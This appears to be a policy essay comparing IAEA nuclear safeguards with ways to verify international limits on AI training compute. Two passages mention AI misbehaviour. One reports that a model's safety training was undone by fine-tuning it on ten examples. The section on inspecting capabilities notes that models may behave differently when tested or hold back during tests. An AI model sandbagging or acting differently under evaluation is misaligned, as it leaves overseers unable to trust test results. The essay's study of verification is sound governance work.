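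Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, doubts that international coordination needs either a crisis or a grand bargain. His project at Cambridge analysed 1,041 policy documents from international bodies as different as NATO, the African Union and the G20. He expected the bodies to divide along geopolitical lines but found them converging on similar priorities, including accountability for algorithms, data protection and cooperation on security. Their methods still differ. On transparency, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them, while the Asia-Pacific economic forum APEC relies on officials to approve a system before it is used. Turbov argues that governments could accept such rules as equivalent without making them identical, and that this kind of convergence is harder to undo than a negotiated deal.

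He even draws the opposite lesson from COVID-19. In his account, governments put AI systems to use within months and turned what they learned into lasting rules. Both readings can be true, because using a tool during an emergency requires much less agreement than sharing vaccines. The same distinction limits his argument about AI, since bodies that converge on data protection and retraining workers have not agreed to stop anyone from building a dangerous model. His evidence is a good reason to expect compatible rules for ordinary AI products, but it doesn't help much in predicting whether Washington and Beijing will restrain their leading developers.

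Relying on a crisis is also risky in practice because the first one might be irreversible. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that governments prepare now, with draft treaties that countries could adopt quickly, limits agreed in advance, an official emergency role for the testing institutes, and pre-defined conditions for using emergency powers, subject to democratic control. Much of this would be useful even if the thesis is wrong. Agreeing on limits in advance would face all six obstacles, but officials can draft a text, or practise shutting down a runaway agent, without committing their governments to anything.

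Chernobyl shows how such preparation helps. The Soviet reactor exploded in April 1986, and by the end of September governments had adopted two binding conventions, one on early warning of nuclear accidents and one on assistance. Fallout over much of Europe had made the danger impossible to deny, but the negotiators could also work through the IAEA, which had existed for 29 years and employed people who understood reactors.

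## How the IAEA works and how it came to exist

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based in Vienna, helps countries use nuclear technology for purposes such as electricity and medicine, and checks that they do not use it to make weapons. It acquired its inspection powers over about forty years, after a much more ambitious plan had failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) found 43 scholarly works that look for lessons about AI in nuclear history.

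A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share to 3–5% for most power stations and to about 90% for weapons. Reactors turn some of the remaining uranium into plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can separate from the used fuel. A country can use the same plants for electricity or for bombs, so inspectors mainly keep track of the material.

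### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to a UN commission that an international authority own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity in the world, starting with uranium mines. Once the system worked, the United States would destroy its bombs. Baruch also insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to use its veto to protect a violator.

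The Soviet Union wanted the reverse order, with a ban on the weapons first and controls later. In December the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could go no further without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Two of the studies Hatz reviewed explain the failure differently. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Zaidi and Dafoe also blame the emerging Cold War, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. The order of the steps gave the Soviet government a good reason to refuse even if the American offer was sincere. It would have had to open its territory and give up its bomb project while the United States still had bombs, and the Americans would have kept their knowledge of how to build more.

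### From a uranium bank to an inspectorate

In December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that governments give part of their uranium to an international agency, which would supply it to other countries for peaceful use. Negotiators agreed on the agency's Statute in October 1956, and it took effect in July 1957. The Statute makes the agency responsible for ensuring that the material it receives is used only for peaceful purposes.

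The uranium bank never became a major supplier, because the United States and the Soviet Union preferred to supply reactors and fuel directly to friendly countries. Inspectors instead began with individual reactors and shipments that governments had agreed to submit, so a country could open one reactor to them and keep another closed.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

By the 1960s both superpowers worried about who would get the bomb next. President John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have it in the following decade. China tested one in 1964, and Soviet leaders particularly feared a West German bomb. In August 1967 the two governments presented identical drafts of a treaty. They left the article on inspection blank because they had not yet agreed on it.

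The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968 and came into force in 1970. McNamara (2024) points out in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* that a framework had taken about 25 years to negotiate and put into practice. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, it became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both saw an advantage in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. The superpowers did not have to be on good terms; they finished the treaty while supporting opposite sides in the Vietnam War.

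The treaty is a bargain between two unequal groups:

- Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and to accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material.
- The five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) promise not to help others get one and to negotiate towards disarmament.
- All members have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and those that have it should help the others.

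Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country that gives up nuclear weapons gets easier access to reactors and fuel, and some assurance that its neighbours are not building bombs either. The five recognised nuclear powers are largely exempt from inspection. Each has voluntarily offered some civilian sites for inspection, but the IAEA inspects only a few. None of the five has disarmed, and other treaty members have complained about this for decades. India and Pakistan never joined the treaty and have tested nuclear weapons. Israel also never joined and almost certainly has them.

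Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. The treaty is probably part of the reason, but so are American and Soviet promises to defend allies, and many governments may never have wanted a bomb.

### Iraq and the growth of inspection powers

The IAEA gained its powers in stages.

| Date | Rule | What inspectors could check |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Statute | Material and equipment that the agency supplied or a government submitted |
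| 1960s | First detailed safeguards rules | Individual reactors, and later other types of plant |
| 1971 | Model agreement for NPT members ("full-scope" safeguards) | All nuclear material in a country, though in practice mostly what it declared |
| 1992 | Board decisions after the discoveries in Iraq | Designs of new plants before construction; the Board also reaffirmed a right to request special inspections |
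| 1997 | Additional Protocol | Many related activities and places without nuclear material |

"Safeguards" is the IAEA's term for its accounting, monitoring and inspections. The weakness of the 1971 system became obvious in Iraq, which had joined the NPT and accepted full-scope safeguards. Inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research centre, Tuwaitha, and found the declared material in place. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave the IAEA much wider access, and inspectors discovered a large secret enrichment programme. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings inspectors had not routinely visited. Iraq had also planned to extract uranium from its declared reactor fuel between inspections and use it in a bomb.

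The Additional Protocol was the main response. Countries that adopt it must declare their uranium mines, research on the nuclear fuel cycle, manufacture of parts for enrichment machines and the purpose of every building at a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit such places at 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site. The protocol is a separate agreement that countries can refuse, but more than 140 have brought it into force.

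The IAEA also achieved one of its best results in Iraq. Inspectors returned in November 2002, and in March 2003 they told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded that month anyway, and their own search found no such programme.

### From declaration to referral

An inspection in a country without nuclear weapons is one step in a longer process.

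1. The government declares its nuclear material and the design of its plants, and keeps the figures up to date. Its own officials collect them from the operators.
2. IAEA staff compare the amounts entering and leaving each plant with the amount still there. They also check one country's reported exports against another's imports.
3. Inspectors put tamper-evident seals on containers and install cameras. If nothing has disturbed a seal, they do not have to measure the contents again.
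4. On a visit, inspectors examine the books, count containers and measure a random sample. A radiation detector can show how enriched uranium is without anyone opening the container.
5. They wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and send these environmental samples to laboratories, which can identify a single microscopic particle. Highly enriched particles in a plant that supposedly makes reactor fuel need an explanation.
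6. Analysts combine the results with satellite images, trade records and intelligence from member states, and look for contradictions.
7. If the government cannot resolve a contradiction, the director general reports it to the Board of Governors, which can find the country in non-compliance and refer the case to the Security Council.

In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also checked more than 24,000 seals, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, collected nearly 1,000 samples and bought more than 2,800 satellite images. The safeguards system covers 191 states, many of which have little or no nuclear material.

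### How much material, and how soon

Inspectors cannot account for every gram, so the IAEA sets a quantity and a deadline. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and some critics think the threshold is too high because a skilled designer could use less.

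The deadlines, called timeliness goals, depend on how quickly a country could turn the material into a weapon.

| Material | Detection goal |
|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | One month |
| Plutonium still inside used reactor fuel | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | One year |

To see why accounting is not enough, take a reprocessing plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, about the amount for which Japan designed its Rokkasho plant. Accountants calculate the material unaccounted for as

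starting stock + receipts − shipments − final stock.

With perfect measurements, the accounts would balance unless somebody had removed material, but measurements of plutonium in hot, radioactive liquid are never perfect. The IAEA treats an uncertainty of 1% as normal for such plants, which leaves 80 kg a year, or ten significant quantities, in doubt. A shortfall of 40 kg could result from theft or ordinary error, and inspectors could not tell which from the accounts alone.

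Reliable detection is even harder. Suppose the 1% uncertainty is a standard deviation, and inspectors want a 95% chance of detecting a theft and a 5% chance of a false alarm. By the usual statistical rule, the missing amount must then be at least about 3.3 times the uncertainty, or 264 kg. To detect a loss of 8 kg in a year with the same confidence, they would need an uncertainty of about 0.03%.

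Accounting every month would reduce the uncertainty to 6.7 kg and the detectable loss to 22 kg, because the plant handles about 667 kg in that time. But 22 kg is still nearly three significant quantities, and a thief could take less than 22 kg each month for a year. The IAEA therefore relies on cameras, seals and instruments inside the plant, and keeps inspectors at large reprocessing plants around the clock while they operate.

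Large amounts of nuclear material can go unaccounted for without being stolen. In 2005 the operators of a reprocessing plant at Sellafield, in England, found that a broken pipe had been leaking for months. The leaked liquid contained about 160 kg of plutonium and had stayed inside a sealed concrete chamber.

### Who decides and who pays

All member states meet once a year in the General Conference, but the 35-member Board of Governors makes most of the important decisions. The outgoing Board picks 13 members, mainly countries with advanced nuclear industries, and the General Conference elects the other 22. The Board can find a country in non-compliance by a simple majority, and no member has a veto.

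Under Article XII of the IAEA's Statute, if the Board finds a country in non-compliance, it must call on the country to correct the problem and report the case to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board's own penalties are mild. It can cut off the agency's assistance, ask for the return of material the agency supplied and suspend the country's membership rights. The Security Council decides on binding sanctions, and its five veto-holders are also the five recognised nuclear powers.

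The agency is small for what it does. In the mid-2020s it had about 2,500 staff, including roughly 300 inspectors, and a regular budget of a little over €400 million a year, of which somewhat more than a third paid for safeguards. Member states fund the regular budget in shares based largely on national income, with the United States paying about a quarter, and they also make voluntary contributions. For much of the period since the 1980s, they have refused to let the budget grow faster than inflation, although the amount of material under safeguards kept rising.

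### North Korea: detection without enforcement

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but accepted full-scope inspections only in 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation two years earlier. Inspectors could test this claim because one form of plutonium slowly decays into americium. Separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows when the plutonium was separated. The samples indicated several operations, so North Korea probably had more plutonium than it admitted.

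In February 1993 the IAEA asked North Korea for a special inspection of two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. The Board referred the case to the Security Council, which urged North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. A 1994 agreement with the United States froze plutonium production for eight years. After the agreement broke down, North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal from the treaty the next month and tested a bomb in October 2006.

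Inspectors had found the discrepancy within months by chemically analysing a small sample. Governments then had about a decade to act before North Korea left the treaty. But China did not want to push its neighbour towards collapse, and a war would have endangered millions of people in South Korea. The IAEA's Board was still discussing North Korea's safeguards in September 2026, as the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6* (2026) records, although inspectors have not worked in the country since 2009.

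### Iran before the 2025 attacks

Iran ratified the NPT in 1970 and concluded its safeguards agreement in 1974. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed an enrichment plant under construction at Natanz. The IAEA began investigating allegations of secret nuclear activities that year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019). Inspectors later found particles of highly enriched uranium at Natanz, which Iran blamed on contaminated equipment from abroad.

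The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, which led to sanctions that year and several later rounds. China and Russia voted for the early rounds. In a 2015 deal, Iran accepted strict limits on enrichment and unusually close monitoring in return for sanctions relief. The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits, but the United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. In 2021, Iran started enriching uranium to 60% and stopped applying the Additional Protocol.

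Despite this reduced access, inspectors could measure the declared stockpile. The IAEA put Iran's stock of uranium enriched up to 60% at 440.9 kg, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). At 60%, that is about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The director general, Rafael Grossi, has said the stockpile would be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, but that this did not mean Iran had a weapon.

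### Iran since June 2025

The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 because Iran had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. The same day, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States later joined the bombing. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to a confidential agency report quoted in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

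The bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three enrichment plants known to be operating, and led to a gap in the inspectors' record of where the uranium was. In late June, Iran suspended cooperation under a new law, complaining that the IAEA had not condemned the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran later allowed visits to some undamaged sites. When a second war began in February 2026, all field inspections stopped until early June, when inspectors returned to the Bushehr power station, according to Grossi's statement to the Board (IAEA, 2026).

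In the quarter before the Board's November meeting, the IAEA again inspected only Bushehr in Iran, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (Murphy, 2026). The agency aims to detect the loss of highly enriched uranium within a month. By early December 2026, it had been unable to verify Iran's stockpile for almost 18 months.

Iran and its critics disagree about who is to blame for inspectors' lack of access to the bombed sites. Iran's ambassador told the Board in September that safe access was "materially impossible". The United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany replied in November that inspectors were ready and faced no technical obstacle. Iran's president has offered to accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement, which suggests that Iran is now partly using access as leverage in negotiations. But a government under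 attack also has some reason to fear that information it gives to inspectors will help others plan further attacks.

The Board was slow to use its main power, which is to report non-compliance. Its Statute requires it to do so, but it repeatedly delayed for more than a year to give Iran time to cooperate. The four Western governments list the delays in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). On 9 September 2026, the Board voted to report Iran by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. The remaining member could not vote because it had not paid its dues.

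China and Russia voted against. Both can veto new sanctions, so the Security Council is unlikely to act, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The procedure was much the same as in 2006, but relations among the permanent members were far worse. The sanctions from that period came back into force in September 2025, under a clause of the 2015 deal that no permanent member could block. Despite them, Iran has not readmitted inspectors to the bombed sites. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported that Grossi asked Iran for immediate access when the Council met in October 2026.

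Iran could also leave the treaty, as North Korea did. Members of its parliament were debating this in November, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). The NPT lets any member withdraw with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Iran's safeguards agreement lasts only as long as its membership, so if it left, inspectors would lose their main legal basis for working there.

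## What an AI agency would have to verify

Nobody can build a nuclear bomb without uranium or plutonium, and inspectors can weigh both. An AI agency would likewise need to track something that every frontier developer needs, that inspectors can count, and that is hard to copy. There are five candidates.

| Candidate | Visible from outside? | Countable? | Hard to copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | No, once they are inside a building | Yes, one by one | Yes, very few factories can make them |
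| Data centres | Large ones, by their cooling equipment and power use | Yes, above a certain size | Yes, they are slow and expensive to build |
| Training runs | Indirectly, by their power use | Roughly, in operations | Partly, since anyone with the chips and the method can repeat one |
| Model weights | No | No, because one copy looks like any other | No |
| Capabilities | Only through tests | No, there is no agreed unit | No, a rival can reach the same ability another way |

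AI chips are the closest equivalent to nuclear material. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that both have civilian and dangerous uses, are expensive and come from few suppliers. However, a radiation detector at a border can pick up plutonium but not a chip. Chips are also reusable, so a developer can use the same machines for one training run after another.

Model weights are the worst candidate for verification because a developer can copy a trained model onto a disk, whereas a country that has built one bomb needs more plutonium to build a second. Inspectors could learn who is able to train a new model by counting chips, but they would learn almost nothing about who has a copy of an old one. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviewed, warn that the release of weights has no real nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

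### How many chips a forbidden run needs

Suppose governments agree that nobody may use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model without permission. (The United States required developers to report runs above that size from 2023 until January 2025.) A developer has chips that each deliver 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and wants to finish in 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds. The number of chips it needs is

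10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000.

Each chip, with its share of the cooling, draws 1.4 kW, so the site draws about 40 MW, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes.

Now suppose better training methods cut the compute needed for the same model tenfold. The developer then needs only 10²⁵ operations, which takes about 2,900 chips and 4 MW. If governments leave the limit at 10²⁶, the run is legal and nobody inspects it, although the model is just as dangerous. If they lower the limit to 10²⁵, inspectors have to search for much smaller sites and supervise many more developers. If methods improved threefold a year, governments would face this choice about every two years. The IAEA doesn't have this problem, because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends mostly on physics.

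Proposed limits already differ greatly. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements or for verifying them, four of which set a numerical limit. The table applies the same arithmetic to each of these limits.

| Training operations | Chips for a 100-day run | Power | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 400 MW | Two proposals would ban larger runs |
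| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 40 MW | The former American reporting rule |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 4 MW | One proposal would ban larger runs and two would license them; the EU's AI Act adds duties |
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.4 MW | The strictest proposal would ban larger runs |
| 10²² | 3 | 4 kW | The strictest proposal would monitor larger runs |

### Ways around a limit on training

A developer can split a training run between sites. In the example, ten data centres of 2,900 chips each could share the original run, and none would draw more than about 4 MW. This used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange data constantly over fast links. Ansari reports that start-ups have now trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) across continents over ordinary internet connections, in one case synchronising the sites only once every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether such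 methods can keep up with the most advanced models. A developer can also divide a run among cloud providers, each of which would see only a small job unless they compared records.

Much of a model's ability now comes from work done after the main training run. Fine-tuning, or further training for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. In the example, that is at most 10²⁴ operations, or 290 chips for 100 days. A developer could also train a large model with permission, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller one that stays below the limit. A model that runs for longer on each question can also do things that one would not predict from its training compute.

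No threshold can cover the problem of open weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than $0.20. They used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, so closed models share the weakness, but a company can monitor its service and close accounts. Nobody has that control over published weights, so an agency would have to act before publication.

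### Which methods are ready

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the inspectors' work into tracking new chips, finding hidden ones, and checking that declared chips do only what the agreement allows. Ansari reviewed 20 hardware-based methods in April 2026 and rated how ready each was. Deployable methods have working systems, near-term methods need engineering but no fundamental research, methods that need research have no working prototype, and speculative methods are only concepts.

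| Method | Rating |
|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Deployable |
| Power monitoring | Deployable for finding large users; near-term for recognising AI work |
| Telling training from other work | Deployable if the operator cooperates; near-term if it does not |
| Chip registry | Near-term |
| Location checks by signal delay | Near-term |
| Training records that inspectors can re-run | Needs research |
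| Secure areas on chips that certify what ran | Needs research |
| Tamper-resistant counters of operations | Needs research |
| Runs that start only if several governments approve | Speculative |

The methods that a treaty between rivals would need most are generally the least ready. The ratings are one researcher's reading of the published literature, and some are already out of date. In April, for instance, Ansari knew of no study that had measured how often power monitoring raises false alarms, but researchers have since published one.

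### Keeping track of chips

A registry would record each chip when it leaves the factory and again whenever it is sold or moved. New chips should be fairly easy to register, because TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced ones and only three companies make the special memory they need.

Older chips are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced so far to the companies that own them. They expect further work to trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Because chips come in whole numbers, a registry could in principle balance exactly, which the accounts of a plutonium plant never do. But an error of 1% would miss enough chips for seven runs like the one in the example, which needs 0.14% of the total.

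Smuggling already leaves many advanced chips unaccounted for. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 of them into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for 15 training runs.

A server at a known location can check whether a chip is where the registry lists it by sending the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into its hardware and returns it. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less shows that the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. A slower reply is only weak evidence that the chip is farther away, since a busy network can also cause delay.

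*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates that the software would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers $2.5–12.5 million a year to run. Nvidia is developing its own version. The method does not work on chips that are in transit or switched off, and a capable state might fake the timing with very fast private links or by taking over a server.

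American politicians have spent much of 2026 arguing over whether to require something like this. A committee of the House of Representatives unanimously approved the Chip Security Act in March. The chip industry's association called the act's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Nvidia, a member, privately told Representative Bill Foster that it could comply, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). By mid-November, legislators were still negotiating whether to include the act in the annual defence bill. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) notes that officials could satisfy the committee's version with "periodic" audits alone, and that a company that knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence.

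A cruder check is to pick chips at random by serial number and give their owners a day or two to send them in. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that owners could deliver them to the nearest American embassy, and an international agency could use its own offices. If a tenth of a country's chips had disappeared, a request for 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 1% had disappeared, inspectors would need to request about 300 for the same chance.

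### Finding hidden data centres

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A 10 MW site needs cooling towers or large water chillers, which are unusual on a building of that size. At 1 MW, the equipment resembles a hospital's or a supermarket's, and at 0.1 MW the whole facility fits into a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten describe software that recognised every data centre above 10 MW in a set of satellite images but missed all four smaller ones.

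The example's original run, at 40 MW, is well above that level, and the tenfold more efficient one is well below it. Utility records don't help much with small sites either, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much electricity as a 0.1 MW data centre. The 10 MW figure comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies can probably do better, but the figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a determined state might conceal even 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

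They conclude that finding hidden sites is the first task to fail as the limit falls. This makes the supply of new chips more important. If inspectors watched every chip factory, the hidden stock could not grow and would gradually fall behind newer chips, so an agreement would be weakest in its first years.

### Checking what declared chips are doing

Most chips in a declared data centre will be doing something permitted, such as running models that answer customers' questions. Inspectors need to know whether some are training a forbidden model instead. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Power use is much more irregular when the chips are running models for customers.

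Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on a data centre's power supply could detect this rhythm. In their simulations, five minutes of readings were enough to detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise they found hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but a full day of readings exposed at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small experiments, the disguise also increased the compute needed to train an equally good model by 93–267%. If the same were true at full scale, the operator in the example would need 56,000 to 106,000 chips instead of 29,000. Nobody has yet tried the method on a real data centre.

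Power readings are much worse at showing how much computing took place, because an operation can use more or less energy depending on the data and the number format. A second study, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), measured this on Nvidia's A100 chips. In the worst case, power readings alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. (The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format.) When inspectors could also re-run the declared work, and under the tightest restrictions on the operator, the figure fell to 0.059. At a site with 50,000 chips, that is still the capacity of about 2,900 chips, enough for the smaller run in the example.

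An agency might be able to detect hidden training with a sensor on each chip. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the electric current of one H200 chip during permitted work, then monitored it for anything different. The sensor detected all 188 episodes of training that he had hidden among ordinary work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in almost nine hours. The software in two earlier tests relied on examples of training instead. It was 97–98% accurate at first, but detected as little as 43% of training when it was disguised in new ways.

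The new method can fail if the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors make the first recording. The sensor can then learn to treat training as normal and miss it later without any sign of a fault. To prevent this, inspectors would have to control the chip completely during that recording. The method's test on one chip with a tiny model is also weak evidence that it would work in a hall of 50,000 chips.

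Instead of measuring the chips, inspectors could check the developer's records by repeating part of the work.

1. During training, the developer saves the weights at intervals and notes which data it used in between.
2. It immediately gives inspectors a hash of each record, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record.
3. Inspectors later pick some intervals at random.
4. A computer that both sides trust repeats the training from the start of each chosen interval.
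5. If the result differs from the saved one, the developer has to explain why.

The hashes prevent the developer from inventing a harmless history afterwards. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a version in which a secure part of a processor reruns only small blocks of the model, which saves much work. But chips do not always add numbers in the same order, so an honest rerun may differ slightly from the original. Inspectors have to accept these small differences without accepting ones large enough to hide cheating.

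Secure hardware could do some of this automatically. In the most developed design, a second processor in a sealed case monitors all data entering and leaving the AI chip, counts the chip's operations and erases its own keys if someone opens the case. Nobody had built a working prototype when Ansari wrote. He cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years before enough chips have the feature. If work began in 2026, enough chips would have it between about 2031 and 2034. Governments can insist on such features because there are few chipmakers, but Ansari thinks this might last only until some time between 2032 and 2036.

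A state with good laboratories could probably defeat the seal on a single chip. Ansari argues that this matters less than it seems, because opening thousands of chips one at a time is impractical and would leave traces inspectors can find. The IAEA's seals work on the same principle. He worries more about a state that secretly changes the design of a chip before the factory makes it, since every copy would have the flaw.

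### Inspectors and whistleblowers

On-site inspection is the most mature method, but people can fool inspectors. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald describe the indictment, according to which the conspirators filled the racks with non-working replicas that carried copied labels and serial numbers, and one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors should switch machines on and ask each chip for its cryptographic signature as well as reading its label. Video inspections are cheaper, but an operator might replace the video with AI-generated footage, so inspectors should ask staff to do something unexpected on camera.

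It is easiest to confirm that a data centre is off, so a complete halt would be easier to verify than a partial limit. An inspector can watch someone cut the power, then leave a meter behind. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a shutdown as the fallback when nothing else gives enough assurance. It would be a very expensive way to settle a dispute.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) includes staff interviews and whistleblower programmes in its verification plan, which can reveal what instruments miss. Neither needs new technology, but whistleblowers need a safe way to contact inspectors and protection afterwards, which an authoritarian government is unlikely to provide. Whistleblowers are most useful for large projects, since a site with 2,900 chips employs few people who could report a violation.

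### Can anyone inspect a capability?

Nuclear inspectors can count a plant's centrifuges, look up how fast each type enriches uranium, and calculate how soon the plant could produce enough for a bomb. AI inspectors would have no similar way to calculate what a model can do from the number of chips. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that arms-control inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and that there is no comparable way to detect a harmful AI system before it does harm.

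Testing the model directly does not avoid the problem. Even cooperating institutes have got different scores from the same model, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that full access to the weights and training records does not solve the problem of models that behave differently when tested.

One reply is that inspectors could track chips instead of measuring capability. The IAEA tracks nuclear material rather than testing whether a country's physicists could design a bomb, because they can't build one without it. Mauricio Baker argues in a 2023 study, which Hatz summarises, that verifying an AI treaty need be no harder than nuclear arms control has been, if governments concentrate on chips and prepare the methods in advance. This is persuasive as long as dangerous models need tens of thousands of chips, but less so as better training methods reduce that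 number.

Governments could also write rules about what developers do instead of what models can do. A treaty might require a developer to declare each large training run, carry out certain tests, guard the weights and wait for a fixed period before release. Inspectors can check each of these steps. They would also need to know that the tested model is the one customers get, and *FlashProve-Next* (2026) proposes a mathematical proof of which model produced an answer. But a developer could follow every rule and still release a dangerous model if the tests missed the danger.

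Finally, tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability more reliably than they can show that it lacks one. A model that fails to break into a secure network may lack the skill, but it may also be holding back or need better instructions. An agreement could therefore impose stricter duties when a test finds a dangerous ability, but should be slow to relax them when a test finds none.

These replies are enough to defend a limit on large training runs or a duty to test, but not a treaty that sets a maximum level of ability and expects inspectors to certify that each model is below it. Ansari expects that limits on compute will eventually need capability tests to supplement them, so governments cannot avoid the problem forever.

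### Keeping secrets during an inspection

No operator would admit inspectors who could copy a developer's weights or the war plans in a military data centre. But an operator could also use secrecy as an excuse to hide a violation.

Measurements from outside the machines expose the fewest secrets, but they can still expose some. Researchers have worked out a model's structure from a chip's magnetic emissions. A meter that reads a whole building's power a few times a second should expose much less than the sensor in Kimpson's test, which took about 200,000 readings a second from one chip.

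For closer checks, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device hashes all the traffic and passes inspectors only the hashes, from which they cannot reconstruct the data. An optical splitter lets the operator read the same signal and confirm that nothing else is leaking out. Inspectors later choose some of the hashes, and the operator sends the matching data to a sealed facility, where computers repeat the work without showing it to the inspectors. If the operator had falsified one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

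Nuclear verification offers a precedent for reporting a result without revealing the data behind it. In the 1990s the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed instruments that could measure the plutonium from a warhead and show only a green or a red light.

The device works only if guards stop anyone from carrying a disk out of the building or laying another cable. Even then, it catches the results of forbidden work only when they leave the building, so it would miss a model that a military trained and used entirely inside.

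Military sites would probably need their own rules. At a base with a few hundred chips, inspectors could count the chips and read the power meter without checking what the chips were computing, because the site would be too small for a forbidden run under most of the proposed limits. A base with 30,000 chips could do the whole run in the example, so exempting it would defeat the purpose. Governments may also fear the registry, since an enemy could use a list of every large data centre to choose targets. Iran has a similar reason to fear inspectors' records of its nuclear sites.

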